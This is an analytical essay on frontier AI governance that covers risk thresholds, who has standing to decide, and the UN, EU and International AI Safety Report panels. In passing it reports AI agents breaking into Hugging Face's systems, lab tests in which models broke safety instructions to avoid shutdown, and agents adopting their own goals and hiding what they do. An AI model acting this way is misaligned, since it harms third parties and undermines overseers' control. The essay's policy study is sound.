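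Even a single regulator's guidance can conflict, as Britain's HSE shows. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which concerns industrial sites where major accidents could happen, states a policy of not enforcing reductions in purely societal risks, though it asks operators to take affordable measures voluntarily in the short term. A hazard like the imagined release would presumably count as such a risk, because the danger is tiny for each person but terrible in total. Yet HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes legal guidance that judgements about costly safety measures should reflect the possibility of "large numbers of people being killed in one go".

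Each limit has a reasonable moral case. An individual limit ensures that no one bears more than a small share of the danger, and it treats a death as equally bad however many others die the same day. A societal limit is based on the idea that mass death does further damage to families, hospitals and governments, which a death count does not capture. Starr thought democracies used a mix of the two outlooks. More precise estimates of the model's risk would not show which mix is right, because the example already assumes perfect estimates.

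### How much evidence is enough?

Even if a legislature set a limit, someone would still have to decide how strong the evidence must be that a model meets it. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. In 1953, the philosopher Richard Rudner made the classic argument that because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, scientists must decide when it is strong enough, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, a claim that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison needs stronger evidence than a claim that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

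Let C be the harm from treating a safe model as dangerous, mostly delay and lost benefits, and let L be the harm from treating a dangerous model as safe. A decision-maker who wants to minimize expected harm should hold the model back once the probability that it is dangerous exceeds C/(C + L). If L is nine times C, the threshold is 10%, and if L is ninety-nine times C, it is 1%. Testing can change the estimated probability that the model is dangerous, but it cannot show how much a life is worth compared with a month's delay.

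Heather Douglas, another philosopher, argued in 2000 that scientists make such judgements long before they reach a final verdict. She cited studies of whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer in rats, in which pathologists disagreed about which slides of liver tissue showed tumours. Counting the doubtful slides as cancer raises the chance of a false alarm, while counting them as healthy raises the chance of missing a real danger. AI testers face similar choices when they decide whether a half-finished attack counts as a success or how hard to push a model to show what it can do.

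On 7 August, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra. Strictly speaking, no tester can ever rule out such a capability. Suppose a model does nothing dangerous in 300 independent test runs. At the usual 95% confidence level, that result is still compatible with dangerous behaviour in 1 run out of 100. To bring the figure down to 1 in a million, a tester would need about 3 million clean runs, and even those would help only if the tests resembled real use and the model behaved no differently when tested. OpenAI's phrase therefore has a definite meaning only if there is a standard for how unlikely the capability must be before the company would say that it had ruled it out.

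The wording also determines who bears the risk of a mistake. The same results can support both "we cannot rule it out" and "we have found no proof of it". A developer that acts on the first statement risks a needless delay, while acting on the second exposes outsiders to a danger the developer may have missed. OpenAI acted more cautiously in August than in September. Those decisions are not necessarily inconsistent, because it had more evidence and better safeguards by September, but both times it was choosing how much doubt to accept on behalf of others.

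Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher of probability, objected to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject anything. They can report a probability and leave the decision to someone else. AI evaluators could sensibly follow this advice by giving a range and showing how the verdict changes across it. But this does not fully solve the problem because, as Rudner had already pointed out, stating a probability means accepting a claim about that probability. In Douglas's example, somebody also has to read the slides before there is any probability to report.

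A better reply is that values influence the evidence but do not determine it. Experts still have many facts to establish once a society has agreed on its goals. After the NRC chose its 0.1% goal, whether a plant met it depended on how often its pumps failed and how far radiation would spread, and a vote could not change either. Bad estimates also mislead decision-makers, whether or not they are elected. Suppose the true yearly chance in the worked example were 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. The expected deaths would rise to 1,000 a year, and each person's risk to about 3 in a million. A parliament relying on the lower estimate would then have approved a release that broke the individual limit it had chosen in good faith, and so would a randomly chosen group of citizens given the same figures.

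This reply is right about the value of expertise, but it assumes agreed goals and a mature method for checking whether they are met, which nuclear regulators had and AI developers mostly lack. When data are thin, experts must fill the gaps with judgement, and those who forecast AI catastrophes disagree widely. Publishing their estimates would at least let others challenge them. HSE faced a similar question about nuclear power. Some experts held that most people only wanted to believe there was no risk at all, but HSE concluded that the public should have an accurate account of important industrial risks and how industry controls them.

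Public rules can also cover part of the choice about evidence. Ziosi and colleagues report that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a safety margin in developers' risk limits. The margin has to allow for tests that miss some of a model's capabilities, improvements to the model after testing, and users who get around the safeguards. Developers' own thresholds often leave out this margin.

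## Who is entitled to a say, and on what grounds?

Measurement alone cannot settle how much risk is acceptable, so it matters who is entitled to decide. People who claim a say mostly appeal to one of six grounds: that the decision affects them, that they must obey the rules, that they never consented to the risk, that they know best, that they own the model and are legally responsible for it, or that voters elected them. These grounds favour different people and justify different degrees of standing, from a right to information to a veto.

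### Being affected

People should have a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. Decisions about frontier AI can significantly affect people who have never used it, so those people should have a say in them.

Political theorists call the first premise the all-affected principle. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to the basic intuition that democracy is good because people who have a say can work with others to reduce the risks in their lives, while people without one are likely to be subject to forces they can hardly control.

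An Australian case fits this intuition well. In June 2026, an incident involving AI agents affected a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The incident was disclosed late, and a parliamentary hearing took place only on 6 October. The people who rely on Medicare had no part in the original decisions about the agents and could not object to something they did not know about. By the time their representatives could ask what had gone wrong, it was too late to prevent it.

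Anyone who had tried to list the affected people in advance would probably have left out Medicare's users, though it seems natural to conclude that they should have had a say. Theorists call the general difficulty of determining who belongs to the group that decides the boundary problem. A group cannot settle its own membership by a vote, because it would first need to know who may vote. The all-affected principle seemed to offer a way to determine membership without a vote.

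The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that the all-affected principle cannot limit the vote to a small group, because who is actually affected depends on which option is chosen. Suppose a developer may either release a model worldwide or delete it. Release would affect people in every country, while deletion would, on a narrow reading, affect hardly anyone outside the company. Nobody could tell who was entitled to vote until the vote was over, and the result would depend on who had voted. To avoid this circularity, the principle has to include everyone whom any of the options might affect. Somebody also has to choose the options, and a different list might affect different people, so the principle has to include everyone whom any option on any possible agenda might affect. That is nearly everyone in the world, on nearly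 every question. It also seems to include people not yet born, who might live with the results of an engineered pandemic.

Goodin did not treat this as a refutation. In a later chapter, *Proximity principle adieu*, he complains that the phrase "boundary problem" implies that membership is a matter of lines on a map. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts his broad reading as the only coherent one but objects that a principle covering everybody can no longer draw boundaries, which was its original purpose. It adds that if people's interests give them the right to take part, it is far from obvious that people with very different stakes should have equal rights. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, point out that any full version of the principle must also specify whether every interest counts or only especially important ones.

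*Defining the demos* (2012) argues instead that only agents can vote, and that not everyone with interests is an agent. The unborn are the clearest example, since they have a great deal at stake but cannot act. The paper concludes that theorists should pay more attention to what any decision-maker may do to others and less to who makes the decision.

A defender of the all-affected principle can accept most of this by giving up the equal vote. Being affected would then entitle people to information and a hearing, roughly in proportion to how likely and how serious the harm is. A hearing can include many more people than a vote can and still serve its purpose, because one person's objection does not cancel another's. A trustee could speak for future people, and the proposed global citizens' assembly is one attempt to hear from people across borders. A strict limit on the risk would probably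 help people who cannot be consulted more than representation would.

### Being subject to the rules

Some theorists prefer the narrower all-subjected principle, which gives a say to everyone bound by the rules. They argue that a body that forces people to obey its rules owes them a justification as equals, and can provide one only by giving them a share in making the rules. This principle gives citizens a strong claim to a say when a parliament passes a law on AI. It also gives a developer's employees some claim to a say over company rules, since managers can dismiss people who break them.

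Giving a say only to those subject to the rules leaves out most of the people frontier AI endangers. For example, no one ordered Hugging Face to do anything in July, so the company was not subject to OpenAI's rules in the ordinary sense.

One reply is that technology companies govern people whether or not they issue orders. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) argues that private companies in practice govern the parts of digital life that the law does not adequately cover. If they hold governing power, they must meet the standards of legitimacy that go with it. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, extend the idea of coercion. They argue that people in modern societies are coerced because they cannot opt out of AI, which medicine, finance and the courts have come to rely on.

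The all-subjected principle works better for a system that screens benefit claims than for a catastrophic risk. A claimant has to deal with the system and accept its rules, but someone whose hospital shuts down after a cyberattack has not been following any rule set by the developer. If "coercion" also covers exposure to danger, the principle becomes nearly as broad as the all-affected principle, and Goodin's problem returns.

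### Consent to an imposed risk

A surgeon who operates without consent wrongs the patient even if the operation goes well. Some people think it is similarly wrong to expose people to a serious risk without their consent. Releasing a dangerous model exposes millions of people to such a risk, so on this view the release is wrong unless they all consent, which gives each of them a veto.

Taken literally, this argument implies that no one may drive. Every car trip exposes pedestrians and other drivers to a small risk of death, and any one of them could refuse. Suppose each of the 10,000 people in a town was 99.9% likely to agree to let the others drive, independently of what anyone else did. The chance that all of them would agree is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. The same rule would also stop aircraft and ambulances from operating, so refusing can harm people too.

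The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a weaker test, under which exposing somebody to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving roughly meets this test. Most people endangered by traffic also benefit from it, including those who don't drive but receive deliveries. Traffic law restrains the worst behaviour, and in most countries drivers must carry insurance that compensates victims. People can argue about whether a particular city's roads meet the test, but it doesn't require drivers to get every pedestrian's consent.

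The Hugging Face break-in plainly fails Hansson's test. OpenAI's experiment put another company's systems at risk, with no warning and no agreed rules for sharing the dangers and benefits. An ordinary release is harder to judge. A developer could argue, and may well be right, that everybody gains from a model that finds software flaws before criminals do. But the developer also profits from the release, so it is a poor judge of whether the terms are fair to everyone else. The weaker test therefore requires somebody other than the developer to set them.

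Users click to accept a developer's terms, but *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* treats consent to digital services as practically worthless. Even if users' consent were worth something, it could not cover third parties who never used the product.

### Knowing better

The case for expert control rests on two premises: the people most likely to decide well should decide, and experts on AI are the most likely to decide well about AI. In *Democratizing AI Governance*, Ter-Minassian (2025) gives three reasons for the second premise before defending a mixture of expert and public control: researchers establish scientific facts by testing rather than by agreement, AI develops faster than the public can deliberate, and popular accounts tend to exaggerate both its dangers and its benefits. Her example is COVID-19, when epidemiologists' expertise took precedence over public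 opinion in decisions about lockdowns. The example supports expert control less than it appears to, because epidemiologists mostly gave advice and governments decided.

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) distinguishes two objections to rule by experts. One is that it may produce worse results than democracy. The other is that it would be wrong even if the results were good, because the experts would be imposing their values on everyone else.

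David Estlund, a philosopher at Brown University, developed the best-known version of the second complaint in *Democratic Authority* (2008). A doctor may know which medicine a patient needs, but that does not give the doctor the right to make the patient take it. Estlund calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to assume that knowing better gives someone authority. He argues that a ruler's authority needs a justification that people with reasonable but different outlooks could all accept, and he doubts that they could agree on who is wise enough to rule. He still thinks competence matters, because if fairness were all that mattered, he argues, a coin toss would be as good as an election.

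In *Against Democracy* (2016), the Georgetown philosopher Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. He argues that citizens have a right not to have high-stakes decisions forced on them by ignorant or irrational voters, just as a defendant has a right not to be convicted by jurors who ignored the evidence. He believes most voters are ignorant or irrational. Because his argument is about incompetence, he can grant that knowing more does not entitle anyone to rule. His possible remedies include extra votes for people who pass a test and a council of experts that can veto laws.

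If a country used a test of technical knowledge to decide who has a say over AI, the test would select people who can judge whether a model could break into a bank's computer systems. Those people would not necessarily know how much risk to accept. Brennan's argument for giving knowledgeable people more political power is therefore a good reason to keep uninformed people from overruling experts on technical facts, but a much weaker reason to let experts decide how much risk to accept.

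Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, disputes the claim that experts produce better results. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), she argues that a large, diverse group can judge better than a small group of experts who think alike, because its members make different mistakes. Suppose criminals will need 10 weeks to find a way around a model's safeguards. Three experts trained in the same method each predict 14 weeks, so their average is 4 weeks too high. Three people with different backgrounds predict 4, 10 and 19 weeks. Their individual guesses are off by an average of 5 weeks, but the mean of those guesses is 11, only 1 week too high.

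Landemore also draws on the jury theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If each voter has a 60% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question and they judge independently, a majority of 3 voters is right about 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. But if each voter has only a 40% chance, the majority of 101 is right just 2% of the time. The theorem also depends on voters judging independently, which citizens would not be doing if they had all read the same company briefing. Diversity is therefore a good reason to include people with different knowledge, but it does not guarantee that a vote of the whole public will be right.

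Sean Donahue argues in *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy* that even an expert system that made excellent decisions would deny the people it governed the chance to achieve something morally good together. Many people might reasonably give up that chance to avoid a catastrophe, so the argument seems stronger for ordinary politics than for emergencies.

### Ownership and legal responsibility

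One argument for letting developers decide when to train and release their models is that they own the models and may have to pay for the harm. Owners may normally use their property as they like within the law, and whoever has to pay for an accident should control the activity that could cause it. This argument has some force, because a company that pays for its mistakes has a reason to avoid them, and splitting control among many parties can leave nobody responsible.

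Owning dynamite does not give someone the right to store it in a block of flats. Liability only deters a company up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a company worth $500 billion can earn $2 billion by taking a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the shareholders' expected loss is at most $500 million, because they cannot lose more than the company is worth. The gamble is therefore profitable for them on average, while other people bear nearly all of the expected damage.

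It is also unclear how much developers would have to pay in practice. In *Big Tech should not get to decide unilaterally which AI risks*, published in The Business Times, a former UNESCO official complains that hacking by AI agents has had no consequences apart from an Australian investigation. She wants a pause on the most advanced models until lawmakers have established clear liability rules.

Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap between the harm companies might cause and what they could pay, although no insurer could cover $50 trillion. It would also require legislation, so this defence of company control depends on public rules. Ownership supports a developer's right to withhold a model it considers unsafe, but not a right to release a model over everyone else's objections.

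### Authorisation by election

Members of a society disagree about how much danger it should accept, and they have an equal claim to be heard. Elections are the usual way for equals to authorise someone to decide for them, so elected officials should set the limits or delegate the task to a body that answers to them. The Business Times column takes this view, and *Power to the People?* (2022) gives a related reason for it. In a democracy, citizens hold rights and decision-makers are accountable to them. A company's participation exercise lacks this basis and cannot replace democratic politics.

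Elections, however, are an imprecise way to control AI policy, because voters choose between parties on dozens of issues at once. The winners may also know little about AI. Delegating decisions to a competent agency helps with this lack of expertise, but it does nothing for people abroad, who cannot vote for the legislature that controls the agency even if a model endangers them just as much.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, Eva Erman and Markus Furendal, political theorists at Stockholm University, assume that AI governance is global and that political legitimacy requires at least a minimum of democracy. They object to judging governance only by its outcomes, because this overlooks how people reach decisions and who takes part. They also distinguish the governance of AI from governance by AI, in which AI systems make public decisions. They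 conclude that much of today's global AI governance lacks features it needs to be legitimate, and that handing certain kinds of decision to AI systems would worsen the problem.

Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, complain that Erman and Furendal explain in more detail how AI governance could be democratic than why it should be. The complaint seems fair. Someone who believes that good results are enough would reject the second assumption. Anyone who accepts it will find the conclusion hard to avoid, because no world electorate exists. Treaties between elected governments can provide indirect authorisation, but some of the governments whose agreement matters most do not hold free elections.

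### Himmelreich's case against "democratizing AI"

Even people who want democratic control may disagree about how much public participation it requires. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, find that people use the phrase "democratising AI" to mean wider use of AI, wider involvement in building it, wider sharing of its profits, or wider influence over its governance. These aims can conflict. A developer that let anyone download and modify a dangerous model would widen its use, but the public could not easily restrict it afterwards.

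In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) gives five objections to the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment.

His first argument is that the demand rests on weak grounds. Participation needs a justification because it is slow and expensive and can lead to worse decisions. Coercion, pervasive effects or involvement in a shared system of cooperation could justify it, but he denies that AI adds any of these. He argues that an algorithm in a courtroom is coercive because courts are. Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that nobody can separate a technology's effects from those of the society that uses it, because designers build values into the system. There is a simpler reply for frontier AI. The agents that broke into Hugging Face created a danger that no court or welfare office was already imposing, and Hansson's test requires a justification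 for imposing a danger even where nobody is coerced.

Himmelreich also considers the demand redundant, since governments already have institutions for making collective decisions. Wielinga and Buijsman answer that laws leave too much open. A law requiring a watermark on AI-generated text, for example, would not imply that the public had agreed to let companies replace translators with AI. It is also hard to find, in OpenAI's published account of the Astra release, an existing public institution whose work extra participation would have duplicated.

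His third objection is that participation takes time, money and connections, which the people with the strongest complaints often lack, so it can give even more influence to those who already have it. Wielinga and Buijsman largely concede this. They suggest paying participants, and asking them to help govern AI rather than design it, since helping with design takes more work and may mainly benefit the developer. *The urban right to AI* (2026) points out that cities already pay for public consultation on physical infrastructure, and that failed or harmful systems cost money too. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* raises the same worry as Himmelreich and favours indirect democratic oversight, partly because direct participation burdens citizens.

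Fourth, he argues that participation is morally short-sighted, leading the public to overlook things and creating moral problems of its own. This can happen, but experts also have blind spots, and a panel drawn mostly from North America and Europe is unlikely to notice all of them.

The last objection is that participation is the wrong response, in theory and in practice, to the injustices that lead people to demand it. Wielinga and Buijsman reply that being heard matters even when it does not change the result. They cite an experiment in which explaining how an algorithm divided goods did not make participants think the division was fairer, but letting them discuss and change it did, even though 80% of the groups left it unchanged. This is useful evidence about perceived legitimacy, but it doesn't establish a right to decide. Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that the participants may also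 have come to trust the algorithm because they found they could not improve on its answer.

Himmelreich proposes making the agencies and executive bodies that carry out collective decisions more democratic, rather than leaving AI to companies. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) consider eight common sceptical arguments to be misconceptions, but accept that democratisation may have real drawbacks. Himmelreich's objections are most convincing against inviting the public into thousands of design choices. They are weak against having a democratically controlled agency set a few limits on catastrophic risk, and his own proposal would support such an agency.

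### From a ground to a hearing, a vote or a veto

The table shows the most that each ground can plausibly support.

| Ground | Hearing | Vote | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being affected | Yes, in proportion to the stakes | Hard to justify, because the group has no clear boundary | No |
| Being subject to the rules | Yes | Yes, on the rules that bind the person | No individual veto |
| Not having consented to a risk | Yes, with an answer | Not by itself | Only for an identifiable party whom someone deliberately exposes |
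| Expertise | Yes | On technical findings | Only under a limit that a public body has set |
| Ownership and legal responsibility | Yes | On the company's own plans | Over releasing its own model |
| Election | Yes | Yes, through representatives | Yes, within the law and the country's borders |

A hearing is the easiest form of standing to justify, and nearly everyone a model endangers has a claim to one. It has to come early enough to affect the decision. Australia's October hearing came too late to give Medicare's users a say in the original decision, though it could still hold people to account for what happened in June.

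A vote requires a defined group of voters. Being subject to common rules and taking part in elections are better grounds for a vote than being affected by a decision, because they define that group more clearly. An expert panel can reasonably vote on whether a test result is sound, but its expertise gives it no special claim to vote on how much risk is acceptable.

A veto needs the strongest justification because it lets one party override everyone else, and blocking a useful model can also lead to deaths. A company should be able to refuse tests of hacking agents on its live systems, since the tester can easily identify the company and ask. When a release exposes millions of people to a small risk, a legal limit on that risk works better than giving each person a veto. An expert agency could then block any model that exceeded the limit, using authority that voters gave the legislature and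 the legislature delegated to the agency. The agency could apply the same limit to risks abroad, but the people it protected there would have no vote on the limit.

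## What authority do expert panels have?

Experts have a good claim to judge technical findings, and three official international bodies now provide them on frontier AI: a 40-member United Nations panel, the International AI Safety Report, and a scientific panel under the European Union's AI Act. None can stop a model. The EU panel comes closest, because it can send a formal alert to a regulator with powers over developers.

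### How the UN chose its panel

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Under the founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), members are to synthesise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in a yearly report that informs policy without prescribing it. They may also write shorter briefs, but military uses of AI are outside their remit.

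The UN had more than 2,600 candidates for the panel, according to AP (2026). The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed them, Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40, and the General Assembly voted on the list as a whole in February 2026. The rules allowed at most two members of any one nationality or affiliation. Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and members must keep doing so. The rules excluded UN employees but not employees of AI developers, and one member, Joëlle Barral of France, has held a senior research post at Google DeepMind.

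The list of panel members passed by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Six months earlier, governments had adopted the panel's terms by consensus, according to a UN summary of that meeting. The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and complained that the selection had not been transparent. The earlier resolution required an open call with published criteria, which partly answers that complaint, but it did not require the reviewers to explain why they preferred one candidate to another.

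Ukraine objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. According to the UN account of the debate, Ukraine's representative alleged that Neznamov had close links to Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank, and saw a possible conflict of interest. Disclosure can reveal such ties, but governments may still disagree about whether someone with them can be independent. Britain's representative asked that the members agree on how to handle their differences of opinion and publish the procedure.

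The panel matters most to governments that have no other source of advice. Fudan University cites a UN count of 118 countries that have taken no part in any influential international process on AI governance. The panel gives these countries the lowest degree of standing, which is being informed.

### What the panel found

In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary assessment, written in about three months. It mainly concluded that AI's abilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. The panel found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems and no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions. It also noted that some systems in laboratory tests had broken safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down.

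The assessment also covers who is able to act on frontier AI risk. By recent estimates, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model. The members counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, but few have been measured for how well they work in practice. They describe an "evidence dilemma," in which a government that waits for good evidence may get it too late to act.

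They acknowledged that they could not say whether AI would raise productivity across whole economies, or how likely AI is to help someone deliberately start a pandemic. They did find that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons.

On 21 September the panel published its first brief, on the Hugging Face break-in. The accompanying release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), attributes the incident primarily to neglected basic cybersecurity. It also raises a graver concern, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. Extracts in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* explain that more capable models would not solve this problem, because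 greater capability helps a system that fails from lack of knowledge but makes one with the wrong goal better at pursuing it.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's brief reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for decision-makers, according to its web page, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. It does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or recommend a policy. This keeps the panel's members within their mandate, which is to estimate risk and leave others to decide whether to accept it.

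The two co-chairs have been less careful about that line. When the July assessment came out, co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, said in a release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) that the risks were "too high". That is a judgement about how much risk to accept. Anyone is entitled to make it, but the assessment does not establish it, and readers could easily mistake it for one of the scientific findings.

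### The Global Dialogue

The same resolution created a separate forum for governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It meets once a year for up to two days, and companies, researchers and civil society groups can take part. El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

According to a UN outline of the format, governments in Geneva were to hear the panel's findings and then discuss themes such as human rights and oversight, in sessions that a government and an outside participant would chair together. The formal product of each Dialogue is a summary that the co-chairs draft. Governments do not have to agree to its text, and the resolution gives the forum no power to make binding rules. The role of states in July was therefore to listen and put their views on record. A better test will come in 2027, when the next co-chairs must seek agreement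 among governments on "common understandings" about priorities.

*AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) describes the intended division of labour, in which the panel builds the evidence and the Dialogue turns it into direction for policymakers. Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI and co-led the Geneva session on safety, compares this with the founding of the UN's civil aviation agency in 1944, after which flying became much safer. But governments agreed on common rules through that agency, so the comparison supports shared rules at least as well as it supports shared science. The Dialogue so far provides only a place to discuss such rules, and many governments would struggle to apply them. An International Telecommunication Union article quotes the researcher Urvashi Aneja, who calls the lack of oversight capacity one of the least-discussed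 divides in AI.

Governments can't edit the panel's findings, but they could end the panel. The General Assembly may decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, the UN's wider digital agreement, in its session that starts in 2027. Support already looks more divided. In November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on supporting the two bodies by only 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions and with India, Brazil and China in favour, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47 abstentions and notes objections from the United States and the EU.

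Most EU members had voted for the panel in February, and CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that Western states mainly resisted the draft's passages on sharing technology. The 57 votes therefore do not show that 57 countries oppose the panel. The Assembly was due to take up the draft in December.

### What three panels can make others do

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. The British government asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to chair it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations have nominated advisers. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel. The EU's panel differs because the AI Act gives its members a role in enforcing a law.

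| | UN panel | International AI Safety Report | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Assess research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts | Assess evidence on the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI | Advise the EU's AI Office and warn it of serious risks |
| Selection | The General Assembly appoints, on the Secretary-General's recommendation | Britain chose the chair; governments nominate advisers | The European Commission selects |
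| Funding | Donations from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund | British government | EU budget |
| Conflicts of interest | Members disclose them; developers' staff may serve | Developers may comment on drafts; the writers decide | Members must be independent of AI providers and publish their interests |
| Dissent | "Broad consensus"; members need not endorse every point | The text describes where experts disagree | The Act has no rule on publishing minority views |
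| What others must do | Nothing | Nothing | The Commission may investigate after an alert, but need not |

Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the EU panel can issue a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the legal test for systemic risk. The panel must give its reasons. After informing a board of national representatives, the Commission may use its legal powers to investigate.

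An alert from the EU's experts is guaranteed to reach the Commission. The Commission can read it and do nothing, but the alert makes inaction harder to excuse later. The rules on alerts and on the Commission's power to demand information have applied only since 2 August 2026, too late for the attack on Hugging Face in July. If the EU's experts now learned of a similar danger from a model on the EU market, they could alert the Commission, which could demand information. The UN panel could only publish a brief, which it did about two months after the attack.

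The EU also has the strictest rule on conflicts of interest. An employee of Google DeepMind can sit on the UN panel after disclosing the job but could not sit on the EU's. The UN's rule allows members who know how labs work, but it also invites some suspicion about their motives. That seems a reasonable trade for a body that only writes reports, but it would be a poor one for a body that can trigger an investigation of a member's employer or of that employer's competitors.

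### Should governments approve the findings?

The UN does not review or approve its panel's findings. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), by contrast, scientists write long assessments and draft a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates then go through the summary line by line, often for days, until none of them objects. The scientists attend and can refuse changes that contradict the underlying chapters.

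This procedure gives governments a stake in the result. A minister can't easily dismiss a sentence as foreign or partisan when the ministry's own delegate agreed to it, and two governments that have approved the same summary can use it as a starting point for negotiation. But approval does not bind them. In December 2018, at UN climate talks in Poland, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming, two months after governments had approved its summary.

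Panels lose some independence when governments must approve their summaries. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the IPCC's 2014 chapter on international cooperation, wrote in a public letter that any text in the matching part of the summary was at risk if it made a single government uncomfortable. Delegates ended up deleting almost three quarters of that part, he wrote. The chapter itself did not change, but far fewer people read the chapters than the summary.

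Line-by-line approval by governments would probably have greater drawbacks for frontier AI than for climate. American and Chinese companies build almost all the leading general-purpose models, so the two governments could remove unwelcome sentences about their own industries. Approval would also be slow. The UN panel published its September brief less than four weeks after OpenAI's main report on the incident, whereas a full IPCC assessment takes several years. On the other hand, the United States never accepted the UN panel's findings in any form, so it can ignore them with little consequence.

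As a compromise, governments could comment on a draft without having a veto, and the panel's members could publish each comment with a reply. The IPCC already does this at an earlier stage of its work. This compromise would also partly meet Britain's request from February.

### How far the experts disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, regularly surveys a panel that includes computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from AI companies. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports its survey from April and May. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert put the date at 2050, and superforecasters, who have unusually good records on other predictions, said 2047. An AI system counted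 as artificial general intelligence only if it outperformed the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

The AI Futures Project is a small group known for a 2025 scenario in which AI surpasses the best human programmers in 2027. Its researchers model how AI progress might continue and add their own judgement, rather than polling a large panel. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) estimate that the length of task AI systems can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months.

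Small differences in doubling time have large effects. The UN panel cites a range of four to seven months for the doubling of the length of certain software tasks that AI systems can do. Suppose a system can now do a task that takes a person 10 hours. After two years of doubling every four months, it could do a task of 640 hours, or 16 working weeks. With a doubling time of seven months, it would reach about 108 hours, or less than three working weeks.

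Respondents to a large survey hold a wide range of opinions but may not have thought hard about the question. A small modelling group states its assumptions, so critics can test them, but its members may share the same mistakes. The two groups also forecast somewhat different things, since a system could write excellent software long before it could match professionals in every other field. The larger panel is not necessarily more accurate, and the institute itself has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

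Experts are even further apart on the danger. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, puts the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people to find out why such estimates differ. The worried half put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical half put it at 0.12%. Neither side's estimate moved much during the study. The participants looked for questions that would soon be answered and might change their minds, but one of the best they found was expected to close only about 1 of the 20 percentage points between them. They agreed more about the long term: the sceptics put the chance that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity over the next thousand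 years at 30%, and the worried group at 40%.

A government that acts on any risk above 1% would act if it asked the worried group and do nothing if it asked the sceptics. Averaging the answers gives about 10%, but only if the panel has equal numbers from each group. Whoever picks the members could therefore decide the policy without anybody noticing.

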